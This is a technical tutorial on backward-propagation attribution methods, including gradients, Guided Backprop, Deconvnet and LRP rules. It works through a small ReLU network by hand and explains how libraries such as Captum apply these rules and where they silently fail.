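# Attribution by backward propagation: how LRP, Deep Taylor and Guided Backprop split a network and map its output back to the input

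## How a backward pass turns a prediction into an attribution map

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving every input feature a score. The features are pixel values for an image classifier and words or pieces of words for a language model. The scores for one chosen output of the network, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its full map has 150,528 scores. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display as a heatmap, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

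People use these maps to check what a model relies on. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark found on very many of the horse photographs. Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Playing the Network Backward*, list recent studies that go beyond inspection and use attributions to correct such faults, steer the text a language model generates and locate the internal components behind a behaviour. An error in the attribution method can then affect anything that depends on its results.

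Propagation-based methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor decomposition and Guided Backprop, compute the attribution map by sending values through the network from the output back to the input. The simplest propagation-based method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, with a single backward pass per map.

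### Layers, weights and the explained output

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the products and usually adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In many image networks this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and an attribution method does not change them.

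A classifier computes a score s_c for each class c, and a final softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one: p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_i exp(s_i). Attribution explains a single number, so the user has to pick a class and then choose whether to explain its score or its probability.

The backward pass usually starts from the class score before the softmax. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, removes the softmax before any analysis and explains the output neuron with the largest activation, though any other neuron would do. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), defines the explained output of a classifier in the same way. One reason, which goes back to Simonyan and colleagues, is that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Another reason is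 numerical. The derivative of p_c, the probability of class c, with respect to that class's score is p_c(1 − p_c). At a probability of 0.99 this is only 0.0099, so a confident prediction yields a gradient close to zero.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities to scores, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can give identical probabilities while their scores, and the gradients of those scores, differ widely. A pixel that raises all scores equally has no effect on the probabilities, yet it can dominate a map of the score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the question unsettled, and proves that Grad-CAM's probability map is a weighted sum of differences between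 the target class's score map and those of the other classes. The choice determines whether a map shows the evidence for a class on its own or relative to the other classes.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases is enough to show how the methods work. There is no softmax; the explained output is y = −h₁ + 2h₂ + 3h₃. For the input x = (2, 1) the forward pass gives these values:

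| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Value after ReLU | Weight into y | Amount added to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The output is −1 + 6 + 0 = 5. One hidden unit lowers the output, another raises it, and h₃ contributes nothing because it is inactive for this input, despite its large weight. Propagation methods differ mostly in how they treat these three kinds of unit.

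### The gradient as a backward pass

The gradient of y is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. Each partial derivative is the rate at which y changes when that input changes and the other stays fixed. For a function with two parts, f(x) = u(v(x)), the chain rule gives the derivative of f as the derivative of u with respect to v times the derivative of v with respect to x. Gradient computation splits the network into parts in this way, finds the derivative of each part, and multiplies these derivatives together, starting from the output.

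In the example, v can be the step from inputs to hidden units and u the step from hidden units to output. Splitting v again into its weighted sums and ReLUs divides the network into three parts with easy derivatives. The pass starts at y with the value 1, the derivative of y with respect to itself.

1. At the output layer, the derivatives of y with respect to h₁, h₂ and h₃ are simply the weights. The hidden units receive (−1, 2, 3).
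2. At the ReLUs, the derivative is 1 where the weighted sum was positive and 0 elsewhere. The sums were 1, 3 and −1, so the pass multiplies by (1, 1, 0) and continues with (−1, 2, 0).
3. At the first layer, x₁ enters the three sums with weights 1, 1 and −1. It receives 1·(−1) + 1·2 + (−1)·0 = 1. The weights of x₂ are −1, 1 and 1, and it receives (−1)·(−1) + 1·2 + 1·0 = 3.

The gradient is (1, 3), which we can check by running the network forward. Raising only x₁ from 2 to 2.1 increases the output from 5 to 5.1, and raising only x₂ from 1 to 1.1 increases it from 5 to 5.3.

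Ancona and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum over paths. They multiply the weights and the derivatives of the nonlinearities along each path from an input to the output, then add up the products. For x₂, the path through h₁ gives 1, since a higher x₂ lowers h₁ and a lower h₁ raises y. The path through h₂ gives 2, and the blocked path through h₃ gives 0. A large network has too many paths to list. With ten hidden layers of 100 units, each fully connected to the next, there are 10²⁰ paths between one input and one output. The backward pass avoids listing them by adding up everything that arrives at a unit before moving on to the layer below.

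Deep learning frameworks carry out this procedure automatically. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) describes it as breaking a program into elementary operations with known derivatives and applying the chain rule to them. The "reverse mode", which runs from outputs to inputs, is efficient when inputs greatly outnumber outputs, as in a classifier with one explained score and 150,528 input values. It needs intermediate values from the forward pass, such as the weighted sums in step 2, whose signs determine which values get through.

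### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how a small change in each input would change the output. It does not divide the output among the inputs. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?". A common form of sensitivity analysis, which they discuss, uses the squared derivatives as scores. In the running example, these scores are 1 and 9. Their sum of 10 is the squared length of the gradient, which has no fixed relation to the output of 5.

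Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts capital after ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and should choose the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars of the predicted 115,000 and the second contributes 10,000. The ranking by contribution is the reverse of the ranking by derivative, and both are correct.

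Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input turns sensitivities into contributions of this kind. This method is called gradient × input. In the running example, it gives 2·1 = 2 for x₁ and 1·3 = 3 for x₂, which add up to the output, 5.

Gradient × input adds up exactly to the output for linear models and, as Montavon and colleagues show, for ReLU networks without biases. Sarpong and Commey's statement that this holds only for linear models is therefore too strict. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every weighted sum without changing its sign, so the output doubles too. The function is therefore linear along the line from zero to the input, and gradient × input accounts for the whole output. A bias breaks this proportionality. If h₂ had a bias of 1, its value would be 4 and the output 7. The gradient would still be (1, 3) and the contributions would still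 be 2 and 3, so 2 units of the output would not be attributed to any input.

Attributions with the correct sum can still divide it among the inputs in different ways. For example, (2, 3), (0, 5) and (6, −1) all add up to 5. Choosing among such splits requires a further principle for passing credit through the hidden units, and the propagation methods differ in which principle they use.

### Decomposition, backward mapping and matching condition

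Alber observed in 2019 that all propagation-based explanations have the form of the gradient computation above. Each algorithm, openly or implicitly, fixes how to break the network into parts and how to carry values backward across each part. In software, a rule also needs instructions about where to apply it. A propagation method therefore consists of three choices:

- The decomposition is the way the method splits the network. A part can be a single operation such as a ReLU, a whole layer, or several neighbouring layers together.
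- The backward mapping, or rule, is a function for one part. It takes the part's inputs, its outputs and the values that have arrived at its outputs, and returns values for its inputs.
- The matching condition is a test that decides which part gets which mapping. It can look at the part's type ("is this a convolutional layer?"), its position in the network or its surroundings.

For the gradient, the decomposition goes down to operations with known derivatives, the mapping multiplies the arriving values by the partial derivative, and the condition selects the derivative formula by the type of operation. In step 2 of the example, the mapping took the ReLU part's inputs (1, 3, −1), its outputs (1, 3, 0) and the values that arrived at those outputs (−1, 2, 3), and returned (−1, 2, 0). Another method could return something else from the same three lists, as Guided Backprop does at the ReLUs, though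 it keeps partial derivatives everywhere else. Deep Taylor assumes a decomposition into parts that are linear or can be treated as linear.

Unlike most other rules, the gradient gives the same result however the network is split. Merging the ReLUs with the first layer into one part, or splitting the sums into separate additions, changes the intermediate steps but still gives (1, 3), because the chain rule holds for every correct split of a differentiable function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) turned this into a requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. Methods that use only the function's gradients meet it automatically. When a method replaces the derivative with another mapping, the chain rule no longer guarantees the same result for every split,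 so different splits of one network can give different maps.

Newer work keeps the same form and the same three choices, but with different mappings. Zimmermann and colleagues, who recast the backward pass as a game between two players, describe gradients, LRP and the rules for transformers as sharing one structure, a backward recursion that routes an amount from each neuron to its inputs. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for reasoning language models, has a separate propagation rule for each of linear maps, attention, gating and normalisation. Its rules split up the finite change from one endpoint value to the other, whereas the gradient would use a derivative at one point.

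### Methods that only query the model

A second group of attribution methods never looks inside the network. They call the model repeatedly on altered inputs and work only with the outputs or gradients that come back. Alber counts the evaluations for three of them:

| Method | What it does | Evaluations in Alber's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two | 32 |
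| Occlusion | Covers one patch of the image at a time and records the output | 3,136 |
| LIME | Switches image segments on and off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs | 1,000 |

The occlusion figure assumes patches of 4 × 4 pixels on a 224 × 224 image; the 8 × 8 patches in Alber's code listing need 784 evaluations. The number of steps for Integrated Gradients and the number of samples for LIME are also adjustable, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. By contrast, a typical propagation method needs one forward and one backward pass, however many features the input has. It is less general than occlusion, which works on any model that returns a number, because it requires access to the network's interior and a suitable mapping for every kind of part in it.

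Querying the network can also measure a different quantity from gradient × input. Setting x₁ to zero in the running example gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 1, so the output is still 2 + 3 = 5. Occlusion therefore gives x₁ a score of 0, while gradient × input gives it 2. As x₁ falls from 2 to 1, the output drops to 4, as the gradient predicts, but below 1 the inactive unit h₃ becomes active and the output rises back to 5. For x₂ both methods give 3. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero agrees with gradient × input on both features, because the gradient is (1, 3) along the whole line from just above zero to x. A contribution of 2 is therefore a share of the output under a particular rule for dividing it, not the amount the output would fall if the feature were deleted.

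The division between the two groups depends partly on software. Alber classifies gradient × input as a query-only method because a single framework call returns the gradient, even though a backward pass computes it. The framework fixes the decomposition, the mappings and the conditions, so anyone who wants a different mapping has to modify the backward pass.

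## Guided Backprop: one changed rule at the ReLU

Guided Backprop computes the gradient, except that the backward pass also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. An older method, the deconvolutional network (Deconvnet), changes the same step differently. Both methods use the ordinary partial derivative everywhere else in the network, so any difference between their maps and the gradient comes from the ReLUs.

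### Three formulas for the same step

Let z be the weighted sum that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and g the value that arrives at its output in the backward pass. The methods send the following value on to the ReLU's input:

- Gradient: g if z > 0, otherwise 0.
- Deconvnet: g if g > 0, otherwise 0.
- Guided Backprop: g if both z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, described Deconvnet as a second network that runs the original in reverse. It repeats three steps on the way back to the input. The first step undoes max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small region of a layer. The forward pass records the position of each maximum in variables called switches, and Deconvnet puts the value back in that position. The second step applies a ReLU to the signal, and the third convolves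 it with flipped copies of the layer's filters.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that flipping the filters gives the derivative of a convolution and that the switches give the derivative of max-pooling. Only the ReLU step differs from the gradient. Zeiler and Fergus chose their ReLU rule because a layer's outputs are never negative after a ReLU, and they wanted the reconstructed outputs to be non-negative too.

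In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two tests and named the result guided backpropagation. They wanted to see what activates a neuron, so they dropped negative values of g, which belong to units that lower its activation. They also noted that both Deconvnet and their own method compute an "imputed" version of the gradient rather than the true one.

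### What the pictures were for

Simonyan and colleagues used the plain gradient to find objects. They took the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel, and used this map to start a segmentation algorithm. The method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although the network was trained without object positions. The winning entry did not have this restriction, and its error was 29.9%.

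Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which patterns activate the feature maps in the middle layers of a network. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one filter produces. For each feature map, they took the nine strongest activations in a set of images and projected each one back to the pixels. In one case the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the feature map responded to grass in the background. The projections also revealed artefacts in the second layer of an existing network. To fix them, Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and halved their spacing, and classification improved.

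Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, so Deconvnet had no switches to use and produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Their explanation is that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which the weights alone can reproduce. A unit in a high layer responds to many patterns, so a picture of it needs information from a particular image. Guided Backprop gets this information from the signs of the weighted sums at the ReLUs.

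Their network shrank its layers by moving some filters more than one position at a time. To compare the methods, they kept the trained network's convolutions but replaced these larger steps with 2 × 2 max-pooling, and the pooling gave Deconvnet its switches. Guided Backprop worked equally well with and without switches, while Deconvnet failed completely without them. They acknowledged that adding the pooling only after training may have put Deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling, and Guided Backprop's pictures were again cleaner.

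They made these comparisons by eye. A clean picture shows that a method recovers visible structure from the image, which was the aim, but it is weak evidence that the scores describe what the network's prediction depends on. Guided Backprop maps can look almost the same when the class or the upper layers' weights change.

Neither Deconvnet nor Guided Backprop was designed to divide a class score among the pixels, but current software allows this use. Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, accepts a class as the target for both methods. It also has separate versions for a single hidden neuron, a use closer to the methods' original purpose.

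### The methods on the small network

In the running example, the three formulas give different results at the ReLUs:

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum z | Arriving value g | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h₃ | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Map for (x₁, x₂)** | | | **(1, 3)** | **(−1, 5)** | **(2, 2)** |

All three methods compute the last row from the first-layer weights in the same way. For Deconvnet, x₁ receives 1·0 + 1·2 + (−1)·3 = −1 and x₂ receives (−1)·0 + 1·2 + 1·3 = 5. For Guided Backprop, only h₂ passes back a nonzero value, so both inputs receive 2. Deconvnet's map contains a negative score because there is no ReLU between the first-layer weights and the input to clip it.

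Guided Backprop sets the backward signal to zero at h₁, the active unit that lowers the output. This removes the negative effect of x₁ through h₁, which raises the score of x₁ from 1 to 2. It also removes the positive effect of x₂ through h₁, which lowers the score of x₂ from 3 to 2. Guided Backprop therefore loses some evidence for the output along with the evidence against it. The two inputs get equal scores, although a small increase in x₂ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₁. The scores (2, 2) would be the gradient if h₁ stayed fixed at its current value.

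Deconvnet also clips the signal at h₁, but it passes the 3 through h₃, which is inactive for this input. Its formula does not depend on z, so in this network it returns (−1, 5) for every input. That is correct for x = (1, 2), where h₁ is inactive, h₃ is active, and all three methods give (−1, 5). For x = (2, 1), Deconvnet still returns (−1, 5), which is the map for the other input. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) says more generally that without pooling layers, Deconvnet shows average salient features and does not explain individual images. In a network with max-pooling, the switches supply the missing information about the input.

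Neither the Deconvnet map nor the Guided Backprop map accounts for the output of 5. Multiplying each score by its input and adding the results gives 2 + 3 = 5 for the gradient, −2 + 5 = 3 for Deconvnet and 4 + 2 = 6 for Guided Backprop. The 6 is the amount that h₂ adds to the output, without the −1 from h₁. Deconvnet starts from the same 6 and subtracts 3, because it treats h₃ as if its weighted sum of −1 had passed through the ReLU unchanged. Without the multiplication, the scores in each of the three maps add up to 4, but this is a coincidence of the weights. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* attributes Deconvnet's problem to the loss of negative evidence and the lack of any normalisation. As a result, no formula relates Deconvnet's scores to the output.

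### One default and one override

Since only the ReLU step changes, a program can take everything else from the framework's gradient computation. Alber shows this with iNNvestigate, a library of attribution methods for the Keras framework. Its default backward mapping is the partial derivative, so Guided Backprop needs a single override. In simplified form the code is:

```
def guided_mapping(inputs, outputs, arrived):
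    clipped = relu(arrived)
    return gradient(outputs, inputs, start=clipped)

if layer contains a ReLU:  use guided_mapping
otherwise:                 use the partial derivative
```

The first line of the mapping replaces negative arriving values with zero. The second calls the framework to compute the layer's ordinary derivative, starting from the clipped values. A Keras layer can hold both its weights and its ReLU, so this one call applies both the test z > 0 and the multiplication by the weights. For the hidden layer of the running example, the inputs are (2, 1), the outputs are (1, 3, 0) and the arriving values are (−1, 2, 3). Clipping gives (0, 2, 3), applying the derivative of the ReLUs gives (0, 2, 0), and multiplying by the weights gives (2, 2).

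Deconvnet takes slightly more work in this design because it leaves out the test z > 0, which is part of the whole layer's derivative. The mapping must therefore differentiate a copy of the layer without its ReLU.

Captum attaches the override differently. PyTorch programmers usually build a network from objects called modules, and a ReLU can be its own module. Captum attaches a hook to every module that is an instance of PyTorch's ReLU class. A hook is a function that the framework calls when it reaches that module, in this case during the backward pass. For Guided Backprop, the hook clips the arriving values after they have been multiplied by the ReLU's derivative, so (−1, 2, 3) becomes (−1, 2, 0) and then (0, 2, 0). Alber clips before multiplying, but the result is the same because the derivative of a ReLU is always 0 or 1. For Deconvnet, Captum's hook ignores the derivative and returns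 the clipped arriving values, (0, 2, 3).

### How the match can fail

If the condition misses a ReLU, the program applies the default mapping, the partial derivative, and continues without reporting an error.

In PyTorch this happens most easily when the network's forward code calls `torch.nn.functional.relu(z)` instead of using a ReLU module. The calculation is identical, but there is no module to attach a hook to. If every ReLU is a function call, Guided Backprop returns the plain gradient, (1, 3) in the example. If a network mixes the two forms, clipping happens only at the ReLUs that are modules, and the resulting map is neither the plain gradient nor a true Guided Backprop map. Captum's current documentation warns about this for both Guided Backprop and *Deconvolution*, and its *FAQ* says to create ReLU modules in the model's constructor instead. Captum's *Guided GradCAM* has the same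 problem because it multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a coarser map of the regions that support the class.

TorchRay, a library from Facebook, makes the change without hooks by redefining the ReLU's backward function while a Deconvnet analysis runs. This kind of replacement can also affect function calls, provided that the model calls the replaced function. Captum does something similar for DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. The current DeepLIFT code intercepts calls to `relu`, `gelu` and several other functions during the forward pass, although the FAQ still lists DeepLIFT among the methods that need modules. Captum's Guided Backprop and Deconvnet code does not intercept function calls.

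A second possible problem is that many programmers create one ReLU module and call it after every layer. This should be harmless for Guided Backprop, because clipping needs no information from earlier calls. The framework also calls the hook every time it computes the module's gradients, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_full_backward_pre_hook*. Captum's FAQ warns against reuse for DeepLIFT, whose code stores reference values on the module, where a later call can overwrite them. Reuse also breaks any rule that depends on a ReLU's position, since the same object may be both the first ReLU and the fifth.

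The third failure affects networks that don't use the standard ReLU. Many newer models, including most transformers, use smooth activation functions instead. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the logistic function of z. Neither is an instance of the ReLU class, so Captum attaches no hooks and returns the plain gradient. It doesn't check whether it found a ReLU, and it prints a notice that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations before it looks for any, so the notice appears for a GELU network too. The leaky ReLU, which passes a small fraction of each negative value, is also a separate class. Springenberg and colleagues used it in their largest network for small images, where Captum's test would have missed every unit.

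Replacing the ReLUs in the running example with GELUs shows the effect. The gradient at x = (2, 1) becomes about (1.19, 2.86), and Captum would return this gradient as the Guided Backprop map. If GELU is added to the condition, the order of clipping and multiplying by the derivative matters, because GELU's derivative is negative for z below about −0.75. Clipping first, as in Alber's code, gives about (2.27, 1.77), while clipping second, as in Captum, gives about (2.02, 2.02). The original method covers only ReLUs, so it gives no reason to prefer either order.

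The Guided Backprop listing, which Alber says already works for arbitrary networks, will run on a network without ReLUs but computes only the plain gradient there. Alber recommends that software detect when a network does not suit a method. For Guided Backprop, the software can count the ReLUs it matches and stop if there are none. A user without access to the code can compare the Guided Backprop map with the plain gradient. The two can agree by chance in a very small network, as they do at x = (1, 2), but in a large image classifier identical maps almost certainly mean that the override was never applied.

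## LRP: sharing out relevance with different rules in different layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the value of the explained output, which is 5 in the running example, among the input features. It works backward from the output one layer at a time, and the share each neuron receives is its relevance. The relevances in each layer should add up to the output value, whereas Guided Backprop's scores have no fixed relation to it.

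### Conservation leaves the rule open

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined LRP by constraints and left the exact formula open. Each neuron sends a number, called a message, to each of its inputs. The messages a neuron sends must add up to its relevance, and a lower neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

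Many divisions satisfy these constraints, including bad ones. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that shares relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the top layer of the running example, h₁ contributes −1 and h₂ contributes 6, so this rule would assign them relevances of 5/7 and 30/7. These sum to 5, as required, but h₁ receives positive relevance even though it lowers the output.

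Checking conservation is therefore useful for finding programming errors but not for choosing between rules. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) applied several LRP rules to VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three dense layers. (In a dense layer, every neuron connects to every input.) All the rules conserved the predicted class's score up to rounding error.

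### Five rules

Let x_i be an input of neuron j and w_ij the weight between them. The input's contribution is z_ij = x_i·w_ij, and the neuron's weighted sum is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, where b_j is the bias. A superscript + keeps positive values and replaces the rest with zero, and a superscript − does the same for negative values. Input i receives the following share of the neuron's relevance R_j, and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all neurons above it:

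| Rule | Share of R_j that goes to input i |
|---|---|
| Basic | z_ij / z_j |
| ε | z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) |
| γ | x_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ_i x_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) |
| αβ, with α + β = 1 | α·z_ij⁺/z_j⁺ + β·z_ij⁻/z_j⁻ |
| z+ | z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ |

The z+ rule is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Some authors, including Montavon and colleagues, put a minus sign before β, so their "α2β1" means α = 2 and β = −1 in the table's formula.

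None of the formulas contains the ReLU. Relevance that arrives at a neuron's output moves unchanged to its weighted sum, and the rule then divides it among the inputs. When LRP splits the network, it treats a layer's weights and activation function as one part. Bach and colleagues point out that the activation function doesn't have to be differentiable. They also applied LRP to an older type of image classifier that contains a discontinuous ranking step.

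**Negative contributions.** Under the basic rule, an input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total receives relevance of the opposite sign. The output neuron of the running example gives −1 to h₁ and 6 to h₂. The γ rule strengthens the positive weights, which reduces the share of the negative ones. With γ = 0.25, the same neuron gives −0.77 to h₁ and 5.77 to h₂. The αβ rule fixes the total positive and total negative relevance, whatever the sizes of the contributions. With α = 2 and β = −1, h₁ receives −5 and h₂ receives 10. The z+ rule, which is based on a Taylor expansion of each neuron, ignores negative contributions and gives all 5 to h₂.

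**Biases.** The basic rule includes the bias in z_j, so the inputs together receive only R_j(1 − b_j/z_j) and the rest goes to the bias. In the earlier example with a bias of 1 at h₂, 2 of that unit's 8 units of relevance go to the bias, the same 2 that gradient × input left unattributed. Leaving the bias out of the denominator distributes all 8 to the inputs, and the map becomes (10/3, 11/3). Published code differs on this point. Montavon and colleagues set the bias to zero in their listing for the z+ rule. Alber gives two listings for the same rule, the first with the bias in the denominator and the second without it. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* treats each bias as a separate node with its own relevance, which shows how much relevance does not reach the pixels.

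The basic rule can give inputs large relevances when its denominator is small. At x = (2, 1.99), the unit h₁ has a value of 0.01 and a relevance of −0.01. x₁ and x₂ contribute 2 and −1.99 to its value, so the rule multiplies its relevance by 200 for x₁ and by −199 for x₂. The inputs then receive −2 and +1.99 from a unit that barely affects the output. An ε of 0.1 in this layer reduces both amounts to about 0.18 in magnitude.

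The drawback of the ε rule is that its stabiliser absorbs some relevance. At the original input (2, 1), setting ε = 1 in both layers gives input relevances of (5/3, 5/3), and a third of the output is lost. Neurons with small weighted sums lose the largest share. In the lower layer, h₁ passes on half of its relevance and h₂ passes on three quarters.

Bach and colleagues proposed the αβ rule to stabilise the propagation without losing relevance, but the rule fails to conserve relevance when a neuron lacks either positive or negative contributions. The unit h₂ has no negative contributions, so no input receives its β part. With α = 2 and β = −1, the formula turns its relevance of 10 into 20, and the two inputs receive a total of 15 instead of 5. Using α = 1 for neurons without negative contributions restores the total of 5.

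A negative output causes a different problem. At x = (2, −1.5) the output is −2.5, with h₁ contributing −3.5 and h₂ contributing 1. The z+ rule gives the whole −2.5 to h₂, the only unit that raised the output. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the αβ rule can reverse the sign of an entire map in this way, because class scores before the softmax are often negative.

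### One network, several assignments

The table shows the running example at x = (2, 1) with different rules in its two layers. "Basic" is the ε rule with ε close to zero.

| Top layer | Bottom layer | Relevance of (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Map for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | (−1, 6, 0) | (2, 3) |
| z+ | z+ | (0, 5, 0) | (10/3, 5/3) |
| Basic | z+ | (−1, 6, 0) | (3, 2) |
| γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.25 | (−0.77, 5.77, 0) | (2.56, 2.44) |

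In the first row, h₁ divides its relevance of −1 in proportion to the contributions from x₁ and x₂, which are 2 and −1. So x₁, which raises h₁'s activation, receives −2, and x₂, which lowers it, receives +1. h₂ divides its relevance of 6 into 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which brings the totals to 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

The third row has the same hidden relevances, but the z+ rule counts only the positive contribution to h₁. x₁ therefore receives the whole −1, and x₂ receives nothing for suppressing h₁, which has negative relevance. The totals are 4 − 1 = 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

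All four maps add up to 5. The first and third rows use the same network, input and top-layer rule, but they rank the two input features in opposite orders. They differ only in the matching condition, which assigns the basic rule to every layer in one row and assigns z+ to the bottom layer in the other.

The γ rule's results move continuously from the first row to the second as γ grows from zero. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites this convergence to the αβ rule with β = 0 as a known property. In the example, the two inputs receive equal relevance when γ is about 0.21.

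*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) recommends larger values of γ, especially in lower layers, because they make the maps more robust and empirically closer to Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's effect on the output, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be added to a reference input. With a reference of zero, the Shapley values in the running example are (1, 4), and raising γ moves the map away from them. The tendency therefore has exceptions, though a two-input network does not refute an observation about large models.

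### A rule as four steps

All the rules that use a single modified set of weights share one computation. Montavon and colleagues write it out for the z+ rule:

1. Run the layer forward with the modified weights: z_j = Σ_i x_i·w_ij⁺.
2. Divide the arriving relevance by the result: s_j = R_j / z_j.
3. Send the quotients back through the same weights: c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺·s_j.
4. Multiply by the layer's input: R_i = x_i·c_i.

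Substituting the first three steps into the fourth gives the z+ formula. For the bottom layer in the third row of the table, the arriving relevance is (−1, 6, 0). Step 1 gives z = (2, 3, 1), step 2 gives s = (−1/2, 2, 0) and step 3 gives c = (3/2, 2). Step 4 multiplies c by the inputs (2, 1), which gives (3, 2).

Step 3 is a gradient. If the values s_j are constants, the derivative of Σ_j z_j·s_j with respect to x_i is exactly Σ_j w_ij⁺·s_j. A program can therefore leave this step to the framework's automatic differentiation. In simplified form:

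```
def lrp(layer, x, R):
    copy = layer with weights max(0, W), no bias, no activation
    z = copy.forward(x)
    s = detach(R / z)
    c = gradient(sum(z * s), x)
    return x * c
```

Detaching s makes the framework treat it as a constant. Otherwise the product z·s would equal R, which does not depend on x in this calculation, so the gradient and the whole map would be zero.

The gradient call lets a rule written for dense layers work for convolutions. A convolution is also a weighted sum, but it reuses a small set of weights at every position in the image. Written as a dense layer, the first convolution of VGG-16 would need a matrix with about 480 billion entries, nearly all of them zero, although the layer stores only 1,728 weights. Steps 1 and 3 avoid this matrix because they need only the layer's forward function and its gradient, which every framework implements efficiently.

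Alber's code implements the z+ mapping in two ways. The first version calls a two-dimensional convolution and its transpose by name, and has to pass along the stride and padding. It does not work for one- or three-dimensional convolutions, or for dense layers, which need a second function. The second version copies the layer, changes its weights and calls the gradient, and it works for every type of convolution.

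For the γ rule, the copy uses the weights w + γw⁺. The basic and ε rules leave the weights unchanged, but the ε rule adds ε to the denominator. The αβ rule needs separate calculations for its positive and negative parts.

Clipping the weights implements the z+ rule only if the layer's inputs are never negative. This is true after a ReLU but usually not at the pixels, because most image networks first subtract an average colour. A negative pixel times a negative weight is a positive contribution, which the clipped copy leaves out. The condition also fails inside newer networks. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* notes that the hidden values of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with GELUs, have both signs.

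### LRP as a gradient with a different derivative

Because the fourth step multiplies by the layer's input, relevance has the form R_i = x_i·c_i in every layer. Following the factors c instead of the relevances turns LRP into a modified gradient computation. Under the basic rule, a neuron with weighted sum z_j and output f(z_j) has relevance f(z_j)·c_j. Dividing by z_j and sending the result through the weights gives

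c_i = Σ_j w_ij · (f(z_j)/z_j) · c_j.

The chain rule has the same form, with the derivative f′(z_j) in place of the ratio f(z_j)/z_j. Ancona and colleagues proved the general result that LRP with the ε rule in every layer equals the input times a modified gradient, in which f(z)/z replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity. The proof covers dense, convolutional and recurrent layers and pooling, but not networks that multiply activations by one another. They implement the method in five lines of TensorFlow code by overriding the derivative of the activation function.

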